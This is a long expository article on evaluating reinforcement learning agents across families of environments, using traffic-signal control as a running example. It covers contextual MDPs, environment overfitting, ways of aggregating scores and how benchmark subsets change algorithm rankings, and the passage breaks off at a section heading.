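# Testing reinforcement learning agents across the full range of conditions they meet in use

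## Tasks, instances and what a test is meant to show

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to make a series of decisions. Engineers have used it for video games, robots, chatbots and cooling systems, and researchers hope to use it for jobs such as timing traffic lights. Published results usually come from tests in a handful of environments, while the job may have hundreds or thousands of versions. How far a result applies beyond the tested environments depends on the purpose of the test.

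The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and the environment is whatever it acts on, which in research is usually a simulator. The agent follows a policy, a rule that maps its current internal state to an action. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a loop in which the policy picks an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its internal state and acts again. At each step the agent also receives a reward, a number the designer has defined to be high when things go well. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the total reward over an episode.

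The standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) writes it as M = (S, A, R, T, p). S is the set of possible states, A is the set of actions, and R is the reward for each step. T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and p is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

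For the traffic signal in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026), the state is the number of vehicles in each approach lane and how long the current lights have been green. An action selects the next pair of phases to turn green from eight permitted pairs. *VissimRL* (2026) defines a phase as a set of traffic movements that can proceed at once without conflict. The reward is minus the sum of all vehicles' delays, each divided by a maximum expected delay of 300 seconds. Delay is actual travel time minus the time the trip would take on an empty road. The simulator generates T, which nobody writes down and which includes everything about how drivers behave and how often cars arrive.

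A training run is one complete pass of the learning algorithm, from a random start to a finished policy. Randomness in the initial network weights, the actions the agent tries and even the hardware can make two runs with identical settings perform very differently. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained a common algorithm, PPO, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of the runs failed, and the usual summary of mean plus or minus one standard deviation excluded the failed runs. A method's score on an environment is therefore an average over runs, and is sometimes a poor description of any single run.

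### One task, many instances

Traffic signal control is a single task, but each controller works at a particular intersection with its own lanes, turns and flow of cars. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call each fully specified version of a task a "point MDP" and estimate that a single task can easily have hundreds or thousands of them. A plainer word for a point MDP is instance, and all the instances of one task make up a task family. The parameters that distinguish one instance from another, such as lane count or hourly inflow, are its context.

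Context can change which policy is best. Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025), in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*, give the example of a controller trained where most cars travel north–south. If it is installed where most travel east–west, queues grow.

The list of relevant parameters can be long. *IntersectionZoo* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024) studies the related problem of controlling vehicle speeds near traffic lights to cut emissions. Its context includes lane lengths, road gradient, speed limits, vehicle age and fuel, temperature and humidity. According to its documentation, most of these come from public records, including OpenStreetMap for the road layout and annual traffic counts for the inflow. Each city is treated as one family and each traffic scenario as one instance.

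Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, gave such families their formal definition. A contextual MDP is a function that assigns to every context c an MDP, M(c). All these MDPs share the same states and actions, while the transition probabilities, the rewards and the starting states may differ. Later authors add a distribution ρ(c) over contexts and look for the policy π that maximises the expected return across the family:

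E over c ~ ρ(c) of R(π, M(c)),

where R(π, M(c)) is the expected return of π on instance c. The context stays fixed throughout an episode.

Formally, c can be treated as part of the state, and Kirk and colleagues' definition combines the two. But Hallak and colleagues point out that the merged model splits into disconnected parts, since a three-lane road never becomes a four-lane road during an episode. Keeping c separate also lets a tester state which instances the agent trained on and which it did not. Kirk and colleagues distinguish context from chance. In their scheme, random noise within an instance does not create new instances, so two mornings with the same average inflow but different individual cars would count as one. Where to draw this line is a modelling decision, and people testing the same task may draw it differently.

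ρ(c) is the deployment distribution when it describes how often each instance occurs, or how much it matters, where the system will be used. A selected-instance evaluation tests the system on one or a few instances that the researcher picked. A family evaluation covers all the instances, or a sample drawn to represent them.

### Three claims that a score can support

Suppose a paper reports that a learned signal controller cut delay by 20%. The value of this result to a reader depends on what the researchers did between training and testing.

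Researchers may train a separate policy on each instance and test it on that same instance. This per-instance training tests the learning method rather than any single policy. Jayawardana and colleagues (2022) use this setting, including in their study of intersections in Salt Lake City, and state that they do not address whether one policy can serve a whole family of instances. Per-instance training makes sense when the instances are known in advance and there is enough computing power to simulate each one. This can be true for a city traffic department with a map and traffic counts, or for a researcher who wants to show that a new algorithm works for signal control. Both risk environment overfitting, which means tailoring a learning method to the test environment at the expense of the environments it is meant for.

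Researchers may instead train one policy on some instances, freeze it, and test it on others, which measures single-policy generalisation. In Procgen, a set of computer-generated video games that Kirk and colleagues use as their example, the agent trains on 200 levels of a game and is then tested on the full range of levels. A manufacturer that ships the same driving software in every car needs this kind of evidence. So does a hospital, because every new patient is a new context and nobody can let an algorithm practise on the patient first. Kirk and colleagues add that checking a policy in a high-stakes setting is likely to be expensive, and auditors would have to repeat the check after each retraining. Papers on this question often report the generalisation gap, which is the return on the training instances minus the return on the test instances. Readers also need the raw test score, because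 a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero.

The remaining possibility is that a paper tested a finished policy under changed conditions. The change may affect sensing, action, dynamics, timing or the scene. For traffic lights, Taschin and colleagues mention a major concert, a severe accident, and a subtler case in which the queues look just as they did in training but the traffic develops differently over the next few minutes. Operators and insurers of an installed system have to decide whether to leave it switched on in such conditions, and a high average score under normal conditions is not enough to decide this.

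Generalisation and survival of a shift overlap. Mathematically, both involve testing a policy on contexts it did not train on, but the tester varies different things. To test generalisation, the tester uses other members of the family the designer meant to serve. To test survival of a shift, the tester departs from the conditions the designer assumed. Kwesiga and colleagues' experiment can be read either way. They simulated one hypothetical four-way intersection and varied the pattern of the cars' origins and destinations. A policy trained on a single pattern did well on similar patterns and got worse on very different ones. A policy trained on diverse patterns beat the conventional controller, which lengthens or ends a green light according to vehicle detectors, even on patterns highly unlike those in training. The results are evidence about how one policy handles many demand patterns, and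 also about how it handles traffic that changes after installation. Because the experiment used only one road layout, it provides no evidence about others.

Some approaches fall between freezing a policy and retraining it fully for each instance. In meta-reinforcement learning, for example, the designer trains a policy to adapt quickly, and it then gets a small amount of data from each new instance. Taschin and colleagues examined one such system for traffic lights, MetaLight, and found reasonably good results under some conditions and errors of up to 22% under others. Scores from these approaches belong in a separate category, and anyone comparing them should state how much data the policy received from each instance.

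Showing that one claim is true does not show that another is. A method could train an excellent controller for each of a hundred intersections, even if none of those controllers worked at a neighbouring intersection. A single policy that performs acceptably at every intersection might still do worse at each one than a controller trained for it.

### From many scores to a judgement

A family evaluation yields one score per instance, and the raw scores are rarely comparable. A delay of forty seconds may be good at a congested junction but poor at a quiet one. Researchers therefore normalise the scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method for Atari video games, which sets a random agent's score to 0 and an average human's to 1, and scales all other scores linearly. For traffic signals, researchers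 commonly divide the method's delay by a baseline controller's delay on the same instance, so a score of 1 matches the baseline and lower is better.

Scores also depend on the choice of baseline. Kwesiga and colleagues criticise many studies for comparing learned controllers only with fixed-time plans, although detector-based control is the prevailing practice. If a better conventional controller cuts the fixed-time delay by 15%, a learned controller that scores 0.90 against the fixed-time plan scores 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06, against the better one, which means it causes about 6% more delay.

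Here is an invented example. A city has three types of intersection, and two methods, A and B, have these normalised delays:

| | Weight | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common type | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Less common type | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Rare type | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| **Weighted mean** | | **0.98** | **0.90** |
| **Mean over the worst 20%** | | **1.60** | **0.90** |
| **Worst case** | | **2.0** | **0.9** |

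A researcher who tested only on the commonest type would recommend A, and by a wide margin.

The weighted mean is Σ pᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ is the score on instance i and pᵢ its weight. For A that is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.98, barely better than the baseline. If the weights are the frequencies of the instances in deployment, the weighted mean is the expected score in deployment. The weights can also express importance, as when a city cares more about downtown junctions than suburban ones. Either way, somebody has to choose them, and the choice can determine which agent wins. With weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, A's mean falls to 0.84 and A wins.

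An agent can have a good mean score and still serve some users badly. Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, point out that if 10% of clients report poor performance, others may stay away however high the average is. They use the mean score over the worst fraction α of instances, a tail average known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks to 0 it becomes the worst case. For A at α = 0.2, the worst fifth consists of all the rare intersections and an equal number of the less common ones, which gives (2.0 + 1.2) / 2 = 1.6. Some papers label the same tail by the fraction left out, so readers need to check which convention a paper uses. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, measure risk instead of return and write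 CVaR at 0.9 for the hardest 10% of tasks.

Reporting only the worst case suits a buyer who can tolerate no bad instance at all, but it ignores every other instance. Greenberg and colleagues also note that in some problems the worst outcome is unavoidable. Some patients will die under any treatment, so good and bad policies would score the same on a measure based only on those patients.

A performance profile plots, for every possible score, the share of instances that reach it, rather than reducing the results to a single number. In the example, 60% of intersections under A have a delay of 0.7 or less, and none do under B. At 0.9, the share is still 60% under A but 100% under B. A's share reaches 90% at a delay of 1.2 and 100% at 2.0. One method "stochastically dominates" another if its curve is at least as good at every score and better at some, and the choice of summary would then hardly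 matter. Agarwal and colleagues report that this rarely happens on benchmarks with many tasks. The curves usually cross, as they do here, and on 55 Atari games the ranking of algorithms changed with the summary measure.

A city that trains a controller for each intersection can also choose the method for each one, an option that is visible in the scores by type but not in any of the single numbers. With A at the common type and B everywhere else, the weighted mean is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.78, well below what either method achieves alone.

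## The argument that testing on one environment misleads

The designer of a method has usually practised on the test environment many times before a paper reports a score. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues argued in *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* (2009) that this makes the score a poor guide to how the method will do elsewhere, and developed the argument two years later in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. They credit the basic worry to Falkenauer, whose *On method overfitting* (1998) warned that concentrating on one set of benchmark problems can easily lead to publications of limited general use.

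### How a designer's knowledge gets into the score

The argument has four premises.

1. A test score matters because it stands in for performance on a target distribution, meaning the environments the method is for and how likely each one is. Nobody needs a policy for Mountain Car, a classic exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill.
2. Every method has settings that a designer must choose, such as how fast it learns, how much it explores and how it represents the state.
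3. The test environment is usually a public simulator, so the designer can try any number of settings on it before the test.
4. Each attempt teaches the designer something about that environment, and the chosen settings carry this knowledge into the method.

A high score may therefore reflect the method's ability to learn or the designer's knowledge of the environment, and the score alone cannot separate them. The extreme case is a "learning algorithm" for Mountain Car that starts with the optimal policy, which researchers already know, and never changes it. No real learner could beat it, although it cannot learn and would fail on almost any other task. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that looks more like normal practice, an imaginary algorithm in which every parameter of the policy is a setting to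 tune. All the learning then happens during tuning and none during the test.

The original Atari test suite had no randomness, so the same joystick moves always produced the same game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the Brute, an algorithm that records the sequences of moves it has tried and follows the best one so far. In an earlier comparison, it had outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues then made the emulator repeat the previous move at random a quarter of the time, and trained each method again. The Brute's average score on Space Invaders fell from 1,432 to 148, while that of DQN, a neural network method, went from 673 to 687. The result shows that the benchmark could reward memorisation, but it is not evidence that ordinary methods were memorising, because the Brute's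 inventors built it to exploit the flaw.

In machine learning, overfitting usually means data overfitting, in which a learned function fits its training examples so closely that it fails on new examples from the same source. Researchers guard against it by holding some data back. Whiteson and colleagues regard it as a minor concern when an agent learns during the test itself, because a simulator produces fresh data on demand. Environment overfitting affects the learning method, and fresh data from the same environment will not reveal it. For example, a method tuned to one intersection can score well there on a thousand new simulated mornings.

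Overfitting does more damage when an agent learns while in use. If a supervised method needs new settings for each data set, finding them mostly takes computing time. An agent that learns in use has to try out bad settings on real traffic or in a real helicopter. Whiteson and colleagues conclude that an overfitted method of this kind "has failed in a fundamental way".

This argument allows for specialised methods. Whiteson and colleagues use "fitting" for customising a method to its target distribution even if it performs worse outside it, which is always desirable. Overfitting is customising the method to the test in a way that makes it perform worse on the target distribution. If a company sells controllers only for four-way intersections, tuning them for four-way intersections in general is fitting, and tuning them for the particular intersection in the simulator is overfitting.

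They add that a target distribution typically contains more than one environment, because with only one, the agent would have nothing to learn about which environment it is in, and a planning method could replace learning. But engineers also use reinforcement learning to find policies in a single simulator that is too complicated for exact planning. If that simulator matches the one environment where the policy will run, the agent's score in it matters in its own right, as they accept for tests that exactly correspond to a real problem.

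### Drawing the test environments at random

The proposed remedy is to test on environments drawn from the target distribution. A generalised environment is a pair G = ⟨Θ, μ⟩, where Θ is a set of environments, each an MDP, and μ is a probability distribution over them. Θ corresponds to the task family, and μ corresponds to the deployment distribution if it describes real use. For example, in one event of the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition, an agent had to keep a simulated helicopter hovering in a wind of unknown speed. Each θ in Θ corresponded to one wind condition.

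In the open procedure, the designer knows G and can practise on as many samples from it as they like. The evaluator then draws a new θ for each trial. This protects against data and environment overfitting, since the designer cannot know which θ will come up. But G may be wrong. If the organisers have limited information about typical winds, a designer can produce an agent that does well in the winds in G but badly in real ones. Whiteson and colleagues call this uncertainty overfitting.

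The secret procedure hides G from the designer, who receives a fixed set of sample environments for tuning, and the evaluator tests on different ones. The agent therefore has to cope with any G that could plausibly have produced those samples. Nobody needs to write G down, as long as somebody can collect examples. The procedure requires a trusted third party to keep the secret, which is feasible for a competition because all the entries arrive at about the same time. *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition* (Whiteson, Tanner and White, 2010) describes how the organisers redesigned their tests to encourage robust methods. Secrecy is probably infeasible for comparing a new method with one from five years ago, because the third party would have to keep the secret for all five years.

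The meta-generalised procedure uses a second layer of random sampling instead of secrecy. H = ⟨Γ, τ⟩ consists of a set Γ of generalised environments and a distribution τ over them. Suppose each G in Γ describes the winds of one region. The evaluator draws a region, runs a series of trials there, and then draws another. The two layers cannot be merged, because trials in the same region are related and an agent can learn about the region as it goes. H can be public because the agent still has to handle uncertainty about G. Whiteson and colleagues say the number of trials required could be prohibitive.

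All three procedures test a learning method. The agent learns in each new environment, as in per-instance training, but the designer is not allowed to retune it for each one. A high score still does not prove that the agent learned. Whiteson and colleagues say that no fixed policy will do well across Θ "except in degenerate cases", and evaluators have to check whether a particular family is such a case. If one cautious policy handles every wind, an agent can store that policy and win without learning, just as in Mountain Car.

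### Combining the scores, and a trial run

Averaging raw scores can mislead because the scale of a reward is often arbitrary. Mountain Car subtracts 1 point per step, but it could subtract 1,000 without changing which policy is best. Whiteson and colleagues give an example with temperatures. The numbers in −32°C and 130°F average 49, and those in −10°C and 100°F average 45, so the first pair looks warmer. With every temperature converted to Celsius, the averages are about 11 and 14, so the second pair is warmer.

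They suggest comparing two agents x and y by P(Sx > Sy), the probability that x outscores y in a random trial on the same environment. A sign test, which counts wins over matched trials, can then check whether this probability exceeds one half. This method needs no common scale, but it ignores the size of each win. In the earlier example of the city with three types of intersection, method A would win 60% of the comparisons, even though its average is worse and it doubles the delay at the rare type. They prefer averages when the environments are similar and μ describes a real uncertainty, such as the wind.

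A trial of the open procedure required an ability that helps across environments but is useless in a test on one. The trial used a form of tile coding, in which an agent divides the possible states into grids of tiles and stores what it learns for each tile. The designer normally supplies the range of each state variable. If the range is much too wide, the tiles are too coarse. The new version started with no range and stretched its grids whenever a value fell outside them.

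The experiment used three families, based on Mountain Car and two other standard exercises, Acrobot and Puddle World. Instances differed in how much noise disturbed the agent's actions, in how the observations were shifted, stretched or distorted, and in whether episodes started from a fixed state. There were three types of agent:

- A, the adaptive agent, worked out the ranges for itself.
- B used one fixed range, wide enough for every instance.
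- C, the "cheater", received the correct range for each instance.

For each type and family, the authors tried 3,024 combinations of settings on 25 tuning instances. They then ran the best combination once on each of 100 new instances, for 70,000 steps per run. A did significantly better than B in all three families (p < 0.05) and roughly matched C.

A would have had no advantage in a test on a single environment, because the designer would have looked up the range and given it to B, turning B into C. The authors concede that the setup is artificial and that they designed the distribution to favour the adaptive agent. The example shows that evaluation on a family of environments can detect an ability that evaluation on selected instances misses, but it does not establish how often this matters.

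They also pooled the three families, and the version of A with the highest average score did significantly worse in head-to-head comparisons than the version chosen by Copeland's method, a voting rule that picks the candidate with the best record in pairwise contests. Lanctot, Larson, Tanner and colleagues (2023) later turned this idea into a general system in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, which treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents.

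### How a few training instances can hide the task

Whiteson and colleagues considered agents that learn during the test. Another problem arises when a designer freezes a policy and moves it to new instances, and *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) traces it to the structure of the task. An environment is fully observed if what the agent sees is enough to determine the best action, and partially observed (a POMDP) if something that matters is hidden. The paper shows that training on a limited number of contexts effectively turns a fully observed environment into a partially observed one, because the agent has not seen enough examples to interpret the information in front of it reliably.

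A small example is a game in which the agent sees a picture of clothing and guesses its category. After a wrong guess, the agent loses 1 point and sees the same picture again, for at most 20 guesses. The picture determines the answer, so the game is fully observed. After training on 10,000 pictures, DQN had learned to always guess the same category for a given picture, so on a new picture it was either right at once or wrong 20 times in a row. Two variants that changed their answer after a mistake did as well as DQN in training and better on new pictures.

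Suppose the training data justify 70% confidence that a new picture shows a shirt and 30% that it shows a coat. These are the expected numbers of wrong guesses:

| Policy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always say "shirt" | 0.3 × 20 = 6 |
| Say "shirt", then "coat" | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |
| Guess at random, without memory, in the best proportions | about 0.9 |

An agent without memory does best when it gives answers in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities, here about 60 to 40. The agent is certain about the training pictures, so all three policies answer correctly straight away, and testing on those pictures cannot distinguish them.

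In the general version, D is the training data and P(M | D) is the probability that M is the true environment given that data. At the start of each episode, imagine drawing an M from this distribution without telling the agent which. Ghosh and colleagues call the result the epistemic POMDP. They prove that a policy's expected return at test time equals its return in this imaginary task,

E over M ~ P(M | D) of J(π, M),

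where J(π, M) is the return of policy π in M. The proof assumes that the beliefs held before training were sound. The best policy for this task generally needs memory, or randomness if it has none, even though the best policy for the true environment needs neither.

A policy can also be optimal in almost every environment consistent with the data and still be a bad choice. In their proof, an agent can stay, which earns nothing, or switch, which earns 1 point per step in environment A and loses c points per step in environment B. If the agent is 99% sure it is in A and c is 150, always switching is optimal with 99% probability, yet its expected reward per step is 0.99 − 1.50 = −0.51, twice the expected loss from choosing between the two actions at random.

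Irpan and Song (2019) argue in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that a benchmark should have a single policy that is optimal on all its training and test tasks. The clothing game meets this condition, since naming the correct category is always optimal, so DQN's failure on new pictures can't be blamed on test instances that require a different policy.

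Ghosh and colleagues also tested their method on four Procgen games for which earlier work had found large gaps between training and test scores. The method trains four policies on overlapping sets of levels and penalises disagreement between them. It beat PPO on three of the games and matched it on the fourth. When they cut the training levels of a maze game from 200 to 50, PPO's score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of its initial random policy.

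### Objections

The "no free lunch" theorems imply, roughly, that no method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. It is still reasonable to ask a method to do well across a target distribution, which is far smaller than the set of all problems. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) quotes Culberson's point that, for search problems, the theorems strictly apply only if arbitrary search landscapes are considered, and a city's intersections are far from arbitrary. Where the theorems do apply, designers have to specialise, so they have even more reason to state what they are specialising in.

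A harder objection, which came up in the city example and which *Position* (2024) also makes, is that the choice of μ can decide which algorithm ranks first. Jordan and colleagues would replace the evaluator's choice with a game in which one player picks an algorithm and an opponent picks the environments that make it look worst. Lanctot and colleagues criticise a related method, Nash averaging, because it can discard most of the tasks and its results can depend heavily on which agents are compared. Lanctot and colleagues leave the weights to the evaluator, which seems right for a city that knows which junctions matter to it. Testing on one environment also involves a choice of weights, because it gives that environment a weight of 1 and all the others 0, though evaluators usually don't say so. An evaluator who is unsure of μ can report the ranking under several versions of it.

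The third objection is that honest researchers do not build their knowledge of the test environment into their agents, and Whiteson and colleagues largely accept it. They assume a self-interested designer so that the procedure will be safe even for people unaware of their own bias, and they agree that Mountain Car results are meaningful when designers ignore what they know about it. Simple environments also catch failures whatever the designer's motives, since a method that cannot learn Mountain Car has a problem. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends them as a sanity check on new algorithms.

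Good faith is hard for a reader to verify, though. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the Atari benchmark, tuned its methods on five games and tested them on 50 others chosen at random. Machado and colleagues found that later researchers followed this procedure inconsistently, and that some tuned their settings separately for each game. As recently as July 2026, *Building2Building*, which presents a new benchmark, cited overfitting to familiar benchmarks as a reason for building more varied ones.

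How much a score from one environment misleads depends on how heavily the designer tuned the method and how much the best settings differ between instances. If a city's intersections were nearly identical, a method tuned to one would lose almost nothing at the rest. The formal arguments do not establish either quantity. In the stay-or-switch proof, c can be arbitrarily large, and so can the loss. The preloaded Mountain Car policy is also invented, and was chosen because it is extreme. Researchers have to run the same methods on the chosen instances and on the wider family to find out how large the error usually is and whether it changes which method ranks first.

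## How researchers choose test environments, and how the choice alters rankings

A researcher who proposes a new learning method usually has to show that it outperforms older ones. *Position* surveyed 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, and found that 131 (91%) compared performance on benchmarks. These comparisons are easiest when everyone uses the same environments. A designer who tested a traffic-signal controller on 200 new intersections would have no earlier scores to compare it with, and would have to rerun every rival method. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning environments, likens standard environments to the control variables of an experiment and describes them as the main defence against results that nobody can reproduce.

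Researchers also tend to choose environments that are familiar. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that reviewers can judge a result better if they understand the benchmark, and that more researchers know video games than the control of stratospheric balloons. The popular environments also come as finished software. In *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world*, Garau-Luis, Crawley and Cameron (2021) reviewed work on the obstacles to real-world use and found that most of the studies relied on the same eight simulators and test suites.

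Computing cost limits how many environments a researcher can add. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) estimated the cost of testing Rainbow, a well-known successor to DQN, on the standard set of 57 Atari games. Rainbow trains for ten days on one graphics processor (GPU) per game, so a single run on every game takes 13,680 GPU hours. Renting the machines would have cost between $10,670 and $35,759, depending on whether the researcher could accept interruptions. For Agent57, a later and stronger method, the range was $30,673 to $110,352. Neither range includes the cost of tuning. A public website listed 17 algorithms with results on all 57 games, and only one came from a group outside Google and DeepMind.

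A rigorous comparison costs far more, because results vary between training runs. To work out how many runs a researcher needs, *Position* tested eight standard algorithms on 14 small, classic environments, running each algorithm about 334,000 times in each environment. It concluded that the usual error bars are unreliable with fewer than 100 runs per algorithm and environment. Identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more under the paper's strictest weighting, in which an opponent chooses how much each environment counts. Many highly cited papers use between one and five runs, and raising that to a reliable number would require at least 20 to 50 times as much computing. At the prices above, 100 runs of Rainbow on each Atari game would cost between $1.1 million and $3.6 million. This is a rough estimate, because the figure of 100 comes from much smaller environments.

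*Position* argues that researchers should put more effort into small experiments that explain why an algorithm works, and does not recommend larger benchmarks. Of the surveyed papers, 35% included such experiments. This may be good advice for algorithm designers, but a city choosing a signal controller still needs to know how well each one performs.

Even researchers with large budgets have no agreed list of instances to test on. The first DQN paper used seven Atari games, the paper that introduced A3C used five of those seven, and another paper used only Q\*bert, Pong and Freeway. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar habit with D4RL, a popular collection of training data in seven groups. Most later papers leave out two of the groups, Flow and CARLA, which cover traffic and driving. For a real task, there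 may not even be a collection to choose from. The number of intersections in a city, for example, depends on its streets and not on a benchmark designer's decision.

### Random, generic and simplified instances

Jayawardana and colleagues identify three common ways of picking an instance to represent a whole task. One is to pick more or less at random, as in a study that trained traffic signal controllers on an arbitrarily selected intersection. A truly random draw would not favour any method in advance, but one draw can't show how much scores vary across the task's instances. An arbitrary pick may also not be random, if the researcher chooses an intersection because it already has a good simulation.

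Another is to use a "generic" instance with the main characteristics of the family. Their example is a study that trained an agent to plan chemotherapy on a generic model of how cancer progresses. An agent's performance under average conditions can differ from its average performance across the family. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time to get through is proportional to 1/(1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use. Suppose three intersections run at 50%, 70% and 90% of capacity. Their times are 2, 3.3 and 10 units, an average of 5.1. A generic intersection at the average load of 70% has a time of 3.3, so a test on it would miss most of the delay, which occurs at the busiest intersection.

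Researchers also tend to simplify the test environment. A study of agents that optimise chemical reactions, for example, assumed that the measuring instruments make no errors. Agents tend to score better on simplified instances, as Jayawardana and colleagues found on three small control tasks. Simplifying can also change how methods rank. If one method's advantage is that it copes with noisy measurements, a test without noise will not show it.

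People can make a test easier without intending to. *WorkWorlds* (2026) gave AI agents the same eight workplace tasks in environments that existed before anyone wrote the tasks and in environments that experts had selected for the tasks. The agents passed 68.0% of the time in the pre-existing environments and 76.7% in the selected ones, because they found the relevant evidence more often. Switching from one expert's environment to another's changed the pass rate by 6.6 percentage points. The three agents gained by different amounts, which altered the gaps between them. The experiment was small and compared finished agents rather than learning methods, but a researcher preparing an intersection for a simulator could affect results in the same way.

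Garau-Luis and colleagues trace part of the problem to a division between two research communities. General researchers develop methods with no particular use in mind. They favour robotics simulations and usually study one difficulty at a time, such as delayed observations or scarce data, although real tasks combine several. Garau-Luis and colleagues listed 17 difficulties and found no work that tackled many of them together. Specialists in a field such as satellite communications start from a real problem, but often judge success by performance in particular scenarios. They tailor their method to those scenarios to beat the best published result, so the method generalises poorly.

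Garau-Luis and colleagues describe the mismatch using two overlapping sets of scenarios: the known problem space, which contains all those the designers know about, and the operation space, which contains all those in which the operator needs acceptable service. Published prototypes use scenarios from the overlap and do not generalise well enough to cover the rest of the operation space. A robot hand that solves a Rubik's Cube is an exception, because its operation space is small enough for one policy to cover. For other systems, designers could look for a policy that generalises better, combine several policies, or leave the hardest scenarios to another kind of controller. Garau-Luis and colleagues warn that building a separate model for each scenario could require too many resources. They base their account on literature up to 2021 and did not measure how much of any operation space the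 published tests cover.

### How often a different subset has a different winner

Castro says researchers often test on subsets of Atari games to save computing, and that they choose these subsets in many different ways. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN, on several subsets, using five runs per game. Their ranking depended heavily on which games were included. The comparison does not show how often the choice of games affects rankings.

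Omi and colleagues studied what they call offline policy learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and cannot try anything out during training. This is useful where experimenting is slow or dangerous. Some of the methods imitate the recorded behaviour, and others use the recorded rewards to improve on it. The researchers trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, which took nearly a million GPU hours. They trained each policy for a single dataset, an approach known as per-instance training.

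The subset analysis used the 57 datasets for continuous control, in which actions are quantities such as the force on a joint. For each algorithm and dataset, Omi and colleagues tried about 200 combinations of settings and averaged the scores of the best quarter. They put all scores on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the policy that produced the data gets 1. Then they summarised each algorithm in two ways:

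- The interquartile mean drops the highest and lowest quarter of an algorithm's scores and averages the rest.
- The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a score of 1, with scores above 1 counting as no shortfall.

ACT, which imitates recorded behaviour by predicting several actions at a time, ranked first by both measures across all 57 datasets. The researchers drew 2,000 random subsets of the datasets at each of four sizes and counted how often another algorithm ranked first by both measures.

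| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.70% |
| 12 | 23.80% |
| 15 | 20.80% |
| 20 | 15.45% |

With 25 datasets, the share fell to about 10%. Subsets of 10 to 20 are not unusually small for this field. The paper that introduced Decision Transformer, one of the ten algorithms, used 12 combinations of environment and dataset for continuous control. Among the random draws, Omi and colleagues found a subset of 10 on which Decision Transformer ranked first by both measures, and a subset of 12 on which BCQ, a third algorithm, ranked first by both.

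These percentages apply to a researcher who picks datasets at random. One who tried many subsets and published the most flattering could get much more favorable results, and a reader who saw only that subset could not tell. The percentages may also understate the problem for datasets outside the collection, because each subset is compared with a full set that includes it. That overlap builds in some agreement, and a subset of all 57 would agree perfectly.

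However, a change of winner need not mean a large loss in performance, because the strongest algorithms often had similar overall scores. In another part of the study, Omi and colleagues set aside each family of environments in turn, took the three algorithms with the best average on the remaining datasets, and tested them on the family set aside. The three included the best algorithm for only 47.4% of the datasets. A user who tried all three and kept the best would still have lost 0.091 on average, on a scale where 1 is the score of the policy that produced the data. A recommendation based on features of each dataset, such as who or what had generated it, cut the loss to 0.030.

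The origin of the data turned out to matter a good deal. The leading algorithm changed from one source to the next:

| Source of the recorded behaviour | Datasets | Leading algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | 32 | IQL |
| Hand-written controllers or planners | 8 | BCQ |
| People | 7 | ACT |
| A planner combined with a trained agent | 6 | ACT |
| Policies trained to imitate other behaviour | 4 | Decision Transformer |

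The researchers measured how well rankings carried over between sources using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and near 0 for unrelated ones. Averaged over all pairs of sources, τ was 0.164 by the optimality gap and 0.173 by the interquartile mean, compared with about 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. So a researcher who tests only on data from trained agents, perhaps because it is the easiest kind to generate, learns less about rankings on the other kinds than the agreement between random groups would suggest. However, some of these groups are tiny, and even the random groups did not agree closely.

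Differences in tuning can also change a ranking. On the 49 datasets where Omi and colleagues could compare them, BCQ did better than IQL with the published settings or the closest available ones, but IQL did better after they tuned both. A change in ranking between two papers may therefore come from the environments, the tuning or both. In the subset analysis, the tuning stays the same, so only the choice of datasets can explain the changes in ranking.

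### The same robot in two simulators

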